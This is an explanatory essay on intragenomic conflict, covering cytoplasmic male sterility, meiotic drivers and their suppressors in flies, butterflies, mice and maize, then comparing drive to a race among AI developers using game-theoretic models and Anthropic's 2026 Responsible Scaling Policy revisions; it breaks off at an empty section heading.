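Many flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen. Their mitochondria and chloroplasts, which have their own small genomes, usually pass to the next generation only through the seeds. A mitochondrial gene therefore gains if stopping its plant from making pollen lets the plant produce even slightly more seeds. Botanists call this loss of pollen cytoplasmic male sterility, because the genes responsible are in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

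Suppose that a normal plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fertilises 100 seeds on other plants, while a male-sterile plant makes 110 seeds and fertilises none. The mitochondrial gene that causes the sterility reaches 110 offspring instead of 100. A nuclear gene copy reaches half of the seeds a plant makes and half of those it fertilises, so its total falls from 100 to 55. A nuclear variant that restores pollen production recovers the lost 45.

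The restorer gains more as male sterility spreads. If half of the plants are male-sterile, the other half fertilise all of the seeds, an average of 210 each. A restorer in a plant with the sterility gene then passes to half of the plant's own 100 seeds and half of the 210 it fertilises, or 155 in total, compared with 55 without restoration.

Cosmides and Tooby (1981), in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*, gathered evidence that this contest is widespread. A 1972 review had described cytoplasmic male sterility in 140 species from 20 plant families, and geneticists had found nuclear restorers in many of them. The sterility usually damages only the pollen-producing parts of the flower, as expected if the mitochondrial or chloroplast gene gains from it. It also appears regularly in crosses between species. Cosmides and Tooby infer that restorers hide old sterility genes within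 each species and that hybrids expose them. This is plausible, but a mismatch between two long-separated genomes could also make hybrids sterile without any history of conflict.

Restorers benefit the whole nuclear genome, since any nuclear gene can be passed on through pollen. The restorer itself is in only half of that pollen, unless it works only inside the grains that carry it, in which case it would gain in the same way as *wtf18-2*. Restoration is close to Leigh's picture of a commonwealth defeating a cabal, but it does not help the population if seeds limit its growth. In the example where half of the plants are male-sterile, restoring them all lowers the average from 105 seeds per plant to 100.

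A restorer also does not return the two genomes to a neutral arrangement. Mendel's rule gives two variants of one nuclear gene an equal chance of being inherited, but no equivalent rule covers a nuclear gene and a mitochondrial one, and pollen that benefits the nuclear gene is useless to the mitochondrial one.

A gene that restores male fertility may also arise too late. In male-sterile plants, selection favours nuclear variants that move resources from useless male parts to seeds, which makes restoration less valuable and less likely. The population can then evolve separate females, while selection favours producing only pollen in the remaining plants. Cosmides and Tooby proposed this as one way that plants with both sexes evolve into plants with separate sexes. If they are right, the majority of genes sometimes adapts to a distortion instead of removing it.

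The suppressors can be sorted by whether their gain depends on restoring fairness or on taking the driver's place:

| Suppressor | Share of offspring it reaches when it works | Source of its gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked, protects every spore | half | Fairness: the carrier regains its lost spores |
| Autosomal, against an X-linked driver | half | Fairness: the carrier has more of the scarcer sex and may be more fertile |
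| Nuclear restorer in plants | half, through both seeds and pollen | Fairness among nuclear genes only, at the mitochondrial genes' expense |
| Resistant Y chromosome | half, up from 10% in the example | Its own escape, with fairness as a by-product |
| *wtf18-2*, protects only its carriers | 67% if unlinked | Partly the driver's place, since rival spores still die |

### Genes that share an interest

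Cosmides and Tooby used the term "coreplicon" for a set of genes whose transmission is greatest under the same conditions. Their main division has five coreplicons: the autosomal genes, the cytoplasmic genes that come from the mother, any cytoplasmic genes that come from the father, and the male and female sex-determining chromosomes. Genes within a coreplicon compete with their own rival variants, but different coreplicons conflict over how the organism should be built. One of Scott and West's cabals can combine several coreplicons.

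Cosmides and Tooby used the idea against the parliament of genes, which they took to mean that all genes have an equal say in producing a trait. Some genes in a cell have far more influence than others. In fruit flies, for example, the single mutation *transformer* turns females into sterile males, overriding the many genes that would have made them female. Cosmides and Tooby also found it implausible that every exploitative mutation has another that can cancel it, and concluded that nobody could predict the winner.

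This defeats the idea of equal influence, but Leigh's argument does not depend on it. His argument requires enough genes at which a suppressing mutation would spread, and the restorers that Cosmides and Tooby themselves described suggest that there often are enough. Their objection is a stronger argument against being confident that suppression will work in any particular case, because one influential gene can do lasting damage before a suppressor appears.

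Gardner and Ubeda (2017) object that the coreplicon leaves out conflicts between genes with the same mode of inheritance, such as the autosomal genes an individual inherits from its mother and those it inherits from its father. Both sets follow Mendel's rule, so no suppressor could gain by restoring fair transmission, but selection on the two sets can still favor different behavior toward the individual's relatives.

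Suppose a male can help his mother's other offspring, who have different fathers, at a cost of C offspring to himself and a benefit of B offspring to them. A gene gains from the act if C is less than B multiplied by relatedness, here the chance that such a sibling carries an identical copy from the same ancestor:

| Gene in the male | Relatedness to the siblings | Gains from helping if C/B is below |
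|---|---|---|
| Autosomal copy from the mother | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Autosomal copy from the father | 0 | never |
| Autosomal gene that acts the same whichever parent supplied it | 1/4 on average | 1/4 |
| X-linked | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If a helper gives up one offspring and its siblings gain three, C/B is 1/3. Copies inherited from the mother and X-linked genes gain, but copies inherited from the father lose. Most genes act the same whichever parent they came from, and a variant of such a gene that caused helping would lose on average. Imprinted genes are the exceptions, because chemical marks from one parent can switch a copy off. Selection can therefore act separately on the gene's effects when it is inherited from the mother and when it is inherited from the father. David Haig's kinship theory of imprinting explains the evolution of these marks by this difference in relatedness.

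### Is the individual's interest the majority's?

Scott and West define the individual's interest as that of the majority of its genes. Imprinted genes are a hard test of this definition because each parent supplies almost the same number of gene copies. In a male mammal, the mother supplies slightly more, because she provides the X chromosome and the mitochondria while the father provides the gene-poor Y. Taken literally, the definition would make the mother's side the "individual" on a majority of a few percent, and helping at C/B = 1/3 would count as good for him.

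Gardner and Ubeda instead average the two sides. The average of 1/2 and 0 is 1/4, which matches the standard prediction for what is best for the individual as a whole, and by that standard he should not help. Majority rule can also produce abrupt shifts. If 51% of the genes favoured a trait value of 10 and 49% favoured 0, the majority's value would be 10 and the average 5.1. If two in every hundred genes then switched from favouring 10 to favouring 0, the majority's value would drop to 0, while the average would fall only to 4.9.

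The two rules usually agree because few genes are imprinted. Most of the genome has a relatedness of 1/4 in the example, so the majority and the average favour the same behaviour. Scott and West's definition is therefore a good approximation for real organisms, but it depends on most genes having the same interest. It leaves an individual's interest undefined when genes are evenly divided.

An even division does not by itself lead to a compromise either. Suppose a gene makes a growth-promoting product, and the father's copies do best when the individual makes 10 units and the mother's copies when it makes 6. The individual itself does best at 8, and each copy starts by making 4. Variants that make more when inherited from the father then spread, as do variants that make less when inherited from the mother. Eventually the mother's copy makes nothing and can go no lower, while the father's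 copy makes 10, the amount that suits it best. Gardner and Ubeda call this the "loudest-voice prevails" principle. For a gene that inhibits growth, the mother's copy is the active one instead.

An unimprinted gene outside the dispute can still benefit, on average, by moving the total back from 10 towards 8, and Scott and West's model of an imprinted gene relies on suppressors of this kind. Without such a suppressor, imprinted genes with opposite effects may evolve ever higher output, each offsetting the other. The individual then uses resources to make both products even if its growth ends up near 8. Gardner and Ubeda add that this balance is fragile, because a mutation that disables one gene leaves the other unopposed and does more damage than it would in a gene that had no opponent.

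## What suppressors have done in natural and laboratory populations

Suppressors have stopped some drivers within a few years, but other drivers seem to have lasted hundreds of thousands of years without being suppressed. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, suppressors of one X-linked driver have spread across Africa only a few years behind the driver. In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, another X-linked driver has stayed at the same frequencies for at least 80 years, and researchers have not found a gene that suppresses it. Both results are consistent with the models, because suppression depends on how strongly selection favors a suppressor and on whether the right mutation ever arises.

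### Segregation Distorter in North Carolina

A male fruit fly with one copy of Segregation Distorter, a driver that kills sperm carrying many *Responder* repeats, can pass it to nearly all his offspring. Yet *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* (Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues, 2009) cites a stable frequency of only 1% to 5% in most populations worldwide.

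The driver might be rare because most chromosomes have lost the repeats that make them vulnerable, or because many flies carry suppressors. Chang and colleagues tested both explanations in 90 inbred strains descended from wild flies in Raleigh, North Carolina. A chromosome with more than about 100 repeats is vulnerable, and the strains averaged between 946 and 1,782, depending on the counting method. Only two strains seemed to have fewer than 100 or so, and the driver barely worked against them. Loss of the repeats therefore cannot explain why the driver is rare in this population.

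Chang and colleagues crossed the other 88 strains with flies carrying a strong version of the driver from Madison, Wisconsin. Without suppressors, all offspring inherit this version. The researchers counted a strain as reducing drive if fewer than 90% of offspring inherited the driver. A son gets his X chromosome from his mother, so they could produce males with either the strain's own X or an X that lacked suppressors by swapping which parent came from the strain.

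| Result | Strains out of 88 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drive reduced in males with the strain's own X | 74 | 84% |
| Drive reduced in males without the strain's own X | 51 | 58% |
| Significantly weaker drive with the strain's own X than without it | 46 | 52% |

The 74 strains include the 51, because drive was never stronger with the strain's own X than without it. The other 23 reduced drive only when males had the strain's X. The preprint's abstract reports suppressors in 52 of 90 strains, a count not explained in the results. It is close to the 51 strains that reduced drive without their own X, but too low to be the total. In the abstract that Chang's institute listed in August 2026, Chang and colleagues instead say "over half of the strains", which is consistent with every count in the table.

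Some of the 51 strains may have no suppressor, because a *Responder* with an intermediate number of repeats also weakens drive. To check, Chang and colleagues isolated single chromosomes from strains in this group. Six of nine second chromosomes and three of seven third chromosomes reduced drive. They multiplied these shares by 58% to estimate that 39% of second chromosomes and 25% of third chromosomes in the population reduce drive. These estimates therefore rest on only 16 isolated chromosomes.

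If these factors occur independently, about five in six wild males with the driver would have at least one. The driver would then seldom reach the 100% transmission it achieves in susceptible flies. The crosses gave no evidence of suppressors on the Y chromosome. The apparent excess of suppressors on the X could be partly an artefact. Males have only one X, so the crosses would detect recessive suppressors there but miss them on other chromosomes. For the same reason, selection in males acts on every X-linked suppressor, recessive or not.

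### What a suppressor of Segregation Distorter gains

Chang and colleagues recombined one strain's suppressing X chromosome with an ordinary X to make 239 mixed chromosomes and measured drive with each. The results clustered around 55% and 100% transmission, as expected if a single region caused most of the suppression. They narrowed that region to a stretch containing 88 genes. *Analysis of a Strong Suppressor of Segregation Distorter in Drosophila melanogaster* had already mapped an X-linked suppressor to a partly overlapping stretch.

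Males with the driver and this suppressor had an average of 225 offspring, compared with 104 for males with the driver alone, roughly as expected if the suppressor rescued the half of a male's sperm that the driver otherwise destroys. Unlike the suppressor in Veller's model, this one gives its carrier more offspring, so selection immediately favors any unlinked gene that rescues his sperm.

If the driver makes up 3% of second chromosomes in the wild, about 6% of males carry it. If unsuppressed carriers there left half as many offspring, as they did in the laboratory, a suppressor on the X chromosome would have an advantage of roughly 3% in males. Only a third of X chromosomes are in males, so its overall advantage would be roughly 1% per generation, eight times the advantage in Veller's example. But the laboratory males each had two females to themselves, and losing half of a male's sperm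 could matter more or less in nature, depending on how often females mate.

There is good evidence that suppressors are common in this population, but less evidence that the driver made them common. Chang and colleagues note that suppressors are also common in Texas, where the driver is absent, but not in Japan. Disrupting any one of many genes changes the strength of drive, so some suppressing variants may have existed before the driver arrived, or may have spread for unrelated reasons. North Carolina seems to have several different X-linked suppressors, which also suggests that suppressors arise easily.

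*B chromosomes reveal a female meiotic drive suppression system in Drosophila melanogaster* (Hanlon and Hawley, 2023) reports laboratory evidence that existing genes can prevent drive in females. B chromosomes are extra chromosomes that an organism does not need, and the ones in these flies do not normally drive. Females with both a disabled copy of the gene *matrimony* and a particular rearranged third chromosome passed on the B chromosomes more often than expected. The normal genes apparently keep transmission fair, even though these B chromosomes have no drive of their own.

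A suppressor of one version of a driver may also fail against another. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, compared the Madison version with one called *SD-5*. The Madison version reduced the amount of small RNA that the testes made from *Responder*, and producing more *Responder* RNA weakened that version's drive. Neither was true of *SD-5*. Chang and colleagues used only the Madison version, so their counts might differ for other versions. The variety of versions in the United States could be one reason the population keeps so many suppressors.

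The driver may also be rare for reasons other than suppression. Wong and Holman (2019), in *Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter*, measured how three versions of Segregation Distorter affected the fitness of young and adult flies, because many drivers are much rarer than simple models predict. Fisher, White and colleagues (2025), in *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency*, point out that the evidence linking suppression to intermediate driver frequencies is only correlational. Some species without known suppressors have drivers at similar frequencies. Chang and colleagues say in their title that suppressors "halt" the driver's spread, but in the text they attribute this partly to the driver's harm to its carriers.

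### How a copy of a driver came to silence it

The Winters system of *D. simulans* is the clearest natural case of suppression whose mechanism biologists understand. Its driver is *Dox*, and its suppressor is *Nmy*, the rearranged copy of *Dox* on another chromosome. Presgraves and colleagues describe how the two interact:

1. *Dox* appears to encode a protein like the protamines, which pack DNA tightly into the heads of sperm. Without suppression, it disrupts the development of Y-bearing sperm, and more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters.
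2. In *Nmy*, part of the sequence copied from *Dox* is present twice, with one copy reversed.
3. When a cell makes RNA from *Nmy*, the two matching parts pair with each other and the molecule folds into a hairpin.
4. The cell cuts the hairpin into pieces about 21 letters long, called small interfering RNAs.
5. These match the RNA of *Dox* and cause the cell to silence it. Y-bearing sperm then develop normally.

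The mutation only had to supply a sequence that matched the driver, in a form the cell's existing machinery would process, and a copy of the driver did so. Broods have an even sex ratio wherever *Nmy* is present, so researchers rarely observe the drive in nature.

Three closely related species, which separated about 250,000 years ago, have 5, 12 and 12 *Dox*-like genes on their X chromosomes, while more distant relatives have none. Each of the three also has two hairpin genes, whose small RNAs appear to match different sets of the *Dox*-like genes. This pattern is consistent with repeated rounds of driving and silencing, though researchers have not shown that every copy drives.

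Edvalson and colleagues list similar silencing by small RNAs in the Durham system of *D. simulans*, the *Stellate* system of *D. melanogaster* and the *Kindr* genes of maize. These cases support Scott and West's expectation that suppression often reduces fitness only slightly. They are weaker evidence about drivers that use unfamiliar mechanisms or several genes at once.

### How long suppression takes to arrive

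Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, describe the fastest well-documented natural case. Over about two decades, an X-linked driver called Paris spread in *D. simulans* from southeast Africa to islands in the Indian Ocean and north to Egypt. It quickly became common wherever it arrived, making populations strongly female-biased. Within years, suppressors on the Y and the autosomes reached the same populations and restored the sex ratio. Price and colleagues also report that resistance to engineered gene drives has evolved in as little as one generation.

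The butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* shows how much the time before a suppressor appears can differ from the time it takes to spread. The distorter is *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that females pass to their offspring and that kills their sons. Males do not transmit the bacterium, so it loses no direct descendants when sons die. The butterfly's nuclear genes do pass through sons, so a variant that keeps sons alive can gain in much the same way as an autosomal suppressor of a driving X.

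According to *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* (Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues, 2019), nearly all females in Independent Samoa carried the male-killing bacterium in 2001, and the population had about 100 females for every male, as it had for at least a century. At that ratio, the average surviving son leaves as many offspring as 100 females. The butterfly has about ten generations a year, and the male-killer persisted in several populations for at least 800 to 1,000 generations without suppression. Then an immigrant brought a suppressor to Independent Samoa, and the sex ratio returned to one to one between 2004 and 2006, in roughly 20 generations.

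| Distorter | Time without effective suppression | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, *D. simulans* | a few years after reaching each population | suppressors restored an even sex ratio |
| Male-killer, *H. bolina*, Independent Samoa | at least 100 years | suppressor spread in about two years |
| Male-killer, *H. bolina*, Borneo | more than 80 years | suppressor spread in the 1970s |
| Male-killer, *H. bolina*, Tahiti | from 1930 | still unsuppressed when Reynolds and colleagues wrote |
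| Male-killer, the butterfly *Acraea encedon* | at least from the 1920s to 2000 | still about 20 females per male |
| Driving X, *D. pseudoobscura* | at least 80 years | no suppressor found |

In Independent Samoa, the suppressor took about 2% as long to spread as it had taken to appear. This supports the simplifying assumption in Scott and West's formula that spread is instantaneous. But the formula leaves out migration, and a population with many neighbours might acquire a suppressor from them far sooner than it would produce one itself.

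Reynolds and colleagues tested whether the mutation took so long to arise because suppression required changes in several parts of the genome that worked only together. They crossed butterflies from the Philippines, where the suppressor is ubiquitous, with butterflies from Moorea, where it is absent, and tracked markers on all 31 chromosomes in the later generations. If sons needed a gene on a given chromosome to survive, every surviving son would have inherited the Philippine version of that gene. Only chromosome 25 fitted this pattern in the seven sons they tested. In an earlier study, all 60 surviving sons had inherited the same region of that chromosome.

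Suppression therefore needs only one region, though it may need either several changes within that region or a single unusual one. In other butterflies and moths this region contains *doublesex*, a gene that helps determine sex, and perhaps few changes to such a gene would save sons without disrupting their development. Insects have evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT within ten years of its first use, under weaker selection, so strong selection alone does not make a mutation likely.

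A large loss of fitness from carrying a suppressor seems a poor explanation for the delay. Rescued males carry *Wolbachia*, which reduces their success with uninfected females, so suppressors face a barrier while the male-killer is rare. Models predict that once more than 90% of females carry the male-killer, even suppressors that greatly reduce fitness can spread. In Samoa, a suppressor could probably have spread despite almost any loss of fitness for a century before one arrived.

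### The ancient driver of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*

In *D. pseudoobscura*, the driving X chromosome, called SR, kills essentially all Y-bearing sperm, so a male that carries it fathers no fertile sons. It makes up about 30% of X chromosomes in populations near the border between Mexico and the United States and becomes rarer towards Canada, where it is absent. Its inversions are more than a million years old and contain over 2,100 genes. Price and colleagues considered five reasons why nobody had found a suppressor:

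- **Researchers missed it.** This seemed unlikely to them, because large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s looked where suppressors should be most common.
- **Drive is too harmless to select for suppression.** Populations with SR have too few males, which rewards genes that produce sons, and the driver has rapidly swept through some laboratory populations and driven them extinct.
- **The species cannot easily evolve suppression.** A South American subspecies has completely suppressed a younger driver called *Overdrive*.
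- **The right mutation has not happened yet.** The species has large populations, several generations a year and a long history with SR, so Price and colleagues doubted this.
- **SR has become nearly impossible to suppress.** They thought this the most promising explanation.

In the last scenario, SR began as a simple driver. A suppressor spread, and then a mutation inside the inversions restored drive. The ineffective suppressor disappeared if it harmed its carriers, while SR kept its new component. After several rounds, a new suppressor would have to overcome all the components at once. Price and colleagues noted a problem with their own proposal. If the old suppressors are gone, the components that evolved to defeat them have no function and should decay, or simpler versions of SR should replace the complex one.

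Later genetic work favours a history of this kind. Fuller, Koury and colleagues (2020), in *Extensive Recombination Suppression and Epistatic Selection Causes Chromosome-Wide Differentiation*, attribute the divergence of SR from the ordinary X partly to selection on combinations of genes. Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026), in *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, reconstructed the chromosome's history and concluded that earlier conflict with suppressors probably shaped its structure. If they are right, suppressors are absent today because those the rest of the genome once produced stopped working.

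Suppressors may exist in species that seem to lack them. Price and colleagues listed *Drosophila subobscura* among five species whose X-linked drivers show stable or patchy geographical patterns. *Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura* (Lyth, Gill and colleagues, 2025) then reported suppression in about 13.5% of wild-derived samples from North Africa. A rare suppressor is easy to miss in a species that few people have studied, though searches in *D. pseudoobscura* have been much more thorough.

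### What holds SR in check without suppression

Something must still offset SR's transmission advantage, or SR would have taken over. One factor is that some females mate with several males. SR males transfer fewer sperm, so they father fewer offspring when their sperm compete with another male's. In laboratory populations containing SR, females evolved to remate more often, and frequent remating made the populations less likely to go extinct. In the wild, females remate more often in the north, where SR is rare.

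Genes that make females remate can therefore limit a driver without interfering with its mechanism. Biologists do not know whether SR caused the difference in remating between north and south, or whether something else selects for frequent remating in the north. Price and colleagues also cite models in which remating alone does not hold SR at a stable frequency, so SR must have some other disadvantage as well.

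That loss probably falls on females with two copies of SR. In one comparison that controlled for the rest of the genome, they had fewer than half as many offspring as other females. Fisher and colleagues also found that females with two copies had fewer offspring and died more often, with or without exposure to a pesticide. Females with one copy had more offspring than females with none, which would help keep both versions of the X in the population. Earlier studies disagreed about these effects, perhaps because they used different methods and larval densities.

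This balance limits the damage but does not remove it. Populations near the Mexican border still produce too few sons, and SR keeps its full transmission advantage in the males that carry it.

### The mouse t-haplotype and maize chromosome 10

The t-haplotype of house mice also appears to be ancient, and Presgraves and colleagues report that extensive surveys have found no established suppressor. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the version. Between 0% and about 30% of the mice in a population carry it.

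The t-haplotype's structure may make it difficult to suppress. At least four driving genes that evolved independently act early in sperm development and disturb a protein that sperm need to swim. Sperm with the t-haplotype make a version of this protein that stays inside them and partly protects them. A mutation that silenced one driving gene would leave the others active, so it might weaken drive only slightly. Price and colleagues thought this complexity was consistent with their idea that old drivers differ from young ones, but said there were too few examples to test it.

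The driver's rarity also makes suppressing it less advantageous. If 30% of mice carry one copy, the driver makes up 15% of all copies of that chromosome. Because it drives only in males, its strength averages about 0.5 across the sexes, and Veller's formula gives an unlinked suppressor an advantage of roughly 2% per generation. If only 10% of mice carry the driver, the advantage falls to about 0.2%. These figures are rough because the formula assumes weak drive, and they leave out any gain from restoring a male's fertility. Even 0.2% should eventually favour a suppressor in a large population, so rarity can explain a delay in suppression better than its complete absence.

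Maize has a partial form of suppression. About 6% of maize lines carry *Ab10*, the driving form of chromosome 10. Plants with two copies make fewer seeds and less viable pollen, which keeps *Ab10* from taking over. The suppressor may be *pseudo-Kindr*, the truncated copies of *Kindr* on some ordinary versions of the chromosome.

*Ab10* has two kinds of motor protein, which pull on different types of repeated DNA. Silencing *Kindr* affects only one of these motors, so it may not stop all of the drive. *Ab10* is also a poor test of whether unlinked genes can restrain a driver, because *pseudo-Kindr* is linked to the chromosome that competes with *Ab10*.

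Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why some drivers readily give rise to suppressors and others do not. The cases here suggest that the answer depends partly on whether an existing silencing system can act on the driver, and on how many separate components a suppressor would have to disable. Counting the genes that would benefit from suppression doesn't account for either factor.

### Why known drivers are an unrepresentative sample

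The drivers biologists know best are the easiest to detect. A researcher needs about ten offspring to have an 80% chance of detecting a driver that reaches 90% of offspring, at the usual 5% significance level. For the driver in Veller's example, which reaches 52.5%, the researcher needs about 3,100 and still has to be able to tell which offspring inherited it.

Small families make the problem worse in humans. Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and Reisinger (2026), in *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, searched a large database of Utah families and found one with a strong bias in the sex of its children. A search through many families will find some with extreme sex ratios by chance, so the result needs independent confirmation.

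Suppression also hides drivers, but crosses between populations or species often reveal them. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) explains why. A driver that has taken over one population has no rival variant there, but a hybrid has both variants, so the driver can work again. A suppressed driver can also become active again in hybrids that inherit it without its suppressor.

| State of the driver | Crosses within the population | Crosses with a population that lacks the driver and its suppressor |
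|---|---|---|
| Active, at an intermediate frequency | biased transmission | biased transmission |
| Present but suppressed | little or no bias | bias in hybrids or their descendants that lack effective suppression |
| Present in every individual, unsuppressed | no bias, because no rival remains | biased transmission |
| Suppressed and since lost | no bias | no bias |

*Overdrive* illustrates the second row. The South American subspecies of *D. pseudoobscura* has an even sex ratio. When researchers crossed it with flies from the United States, the hybrid sons were almost sterile, but as they aged, some produced a little working sperm and fathered mostly daughters. The subspecies had carried the driver all along but had completely suppressed it.

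Hybrid crosses can also give misleading results. If one copy of a suppressor is enough to stop drive, every first-generation hybrid may inherit it, and drive will appear only among later descendants that have lost it. The method also requires finding a population that never had the driver, and hybrids may be sterile for reasons unrelated to drive.

Scott and West treat the cases in which distortion appears only in hybrids as support for their claim that genomes generally suppress trait distorters. This support is limited, because a hybrid may instead reveal a driver that spread through the whole population without being suppressed. Estimating how many hidden drivers are of each kind would require crosses designed to tell the two apart, in many more species.

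Known cases are therefore biased in more than one direction. Failures of suppression look more common than they are because a successfully suppressed driver can decay or disappear, whereas an unsuppressed driver at a stable frequency remains visible for decades. But some failures are also missing from the record, because an X-linked driver that takes over completely can eliminate its population, and a driver on another chromosome can spread to every individual and leave no visible bias.

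Presgraves and colleagues suggest searching genomes for traces of past drive. For example, some gene families active in the testes have multiplied on both the X and the Y chromosome of mice and fruit flies, as might happen if each chromosome's copies counteracted the other's. This search would not depend on observing broods or dead spores. Researchers would still need experiments to confirm each case, and a driver that stopped working long ago may have decayed too far to test.

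## The AI race compared with meiotic drive, point by point

Meiotic drive is a useful model for an AI race only to the extent that governments and firms would gain from restraining the race, as a suppressor gains from stopping a driver. Game-theoretic models of AI races are one way to check whether they would.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level q, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. The team with the highest x − q finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q.

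A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, cutting precautions affects the result of the race more than capability does.

Suppose two teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and expects 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own choice, both teams choose a safety level of q = 0.5. The risk of disaster is then 50%, and each team expects only 0.25.

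The general result for this case follows from weighing a small cut in safety, ε:

1. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth q − q(1 − e), or qe.
3. The cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway.
4. The gain and the loss are equal when q = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability chooses q = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. When every team knows everything, the strongest wins and takes only the precautions that its lead over the second team allows. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

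| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity increases the risk in every case. More teams usually increase it too, but not when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams cut safety and the strongest of five is rarely weak. The risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale for capability, so they show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk but do not estimate the danger of a real race.

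### When sanctions help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever does better. An unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one but has a probability d of a disaster in which it loses everything. If the prize is large and can be won soon, the outcome depends on v and d.

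Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones reach it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − d, so developers as a group do better by being safe when d is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so imitation favors unsafe development until d reaches 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only when d is between them, because below 0.33 the developers do best if all take the risk, and above 0.78 the danger is enough to deter them.

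If the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, safe developers can prevail at levels of risk where unsafe developers would win a short race. In a short race, even starting safe and then copying the rival's last move does not help.

In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, some safe developers slow down an unsafe rival but lose some of their own speed in doing so. They might report misconduct to the authorities or refuse to collaborate. If both sides lose the same amount of speed, and that amount is at least the unsafe developer's whole speed, sanctioning beats unsafe development throughout the range where regulation is needed. Weaker sanctions do so in only part of that range.

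When the risk of disaster is low, sanctions that slow a rival a lot while setting the sanctioner back only a little also suppress unsafe development that would have left developers better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewarding safe rivals by speeding them up avoids the problem, but it mostly works less well than sanctions where regulation is needed. They recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high. In both papers developers lose their gains in a disaster, but neither paper counts losses to outsiders. Counting those losses would widen the range of conditions where restraint is worthwhile.

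### Evidence that competition weakens restraint

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their choices depended on the opponent's previous choice and their own position, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Because this was a game, it is only indirect evidence of how company boards and governments respond to such incentives.

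A change of policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is more direct evidence. In 2023 the company adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

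Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer contains that general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Two conditional commitments to delay remain:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
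- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety, and delay until it does.

In the policy, Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

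In an accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

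These are a company's explanations of its own conduct, and a company that found the pledge expensive might give the same ones. The ambiguity of the thresholds would have been a problem even without rivals. Still, the second condition for delay explicitly depends on what competitors do, so competition now affects the written rules as well as the justification for them. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026, and kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

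### Who loses from the race

A driver that is still spreading gains at the expense of the genes unlinked to it, and it would lose if they suppressed it. Developers in a race, by contrast, also harm one another. In the example with two teams, racing cuts each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. Both teams would gain from a rule that held them both to full precautions, so they could consent to it.

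Outsiders also lose. Someone who values a successful AI at 1, whoever builds it, loses 0.5 when the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50%. But the line between outsiders and racers is less clear than the line between unlinked genes and a driver. A government may want its own country's developers to win, and customers and shareholders share in the gains. A state can also decide to enter the race, while a gene's position on the chromosomes determines whether it gains from a driver.

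### What a suppressor gains by acting

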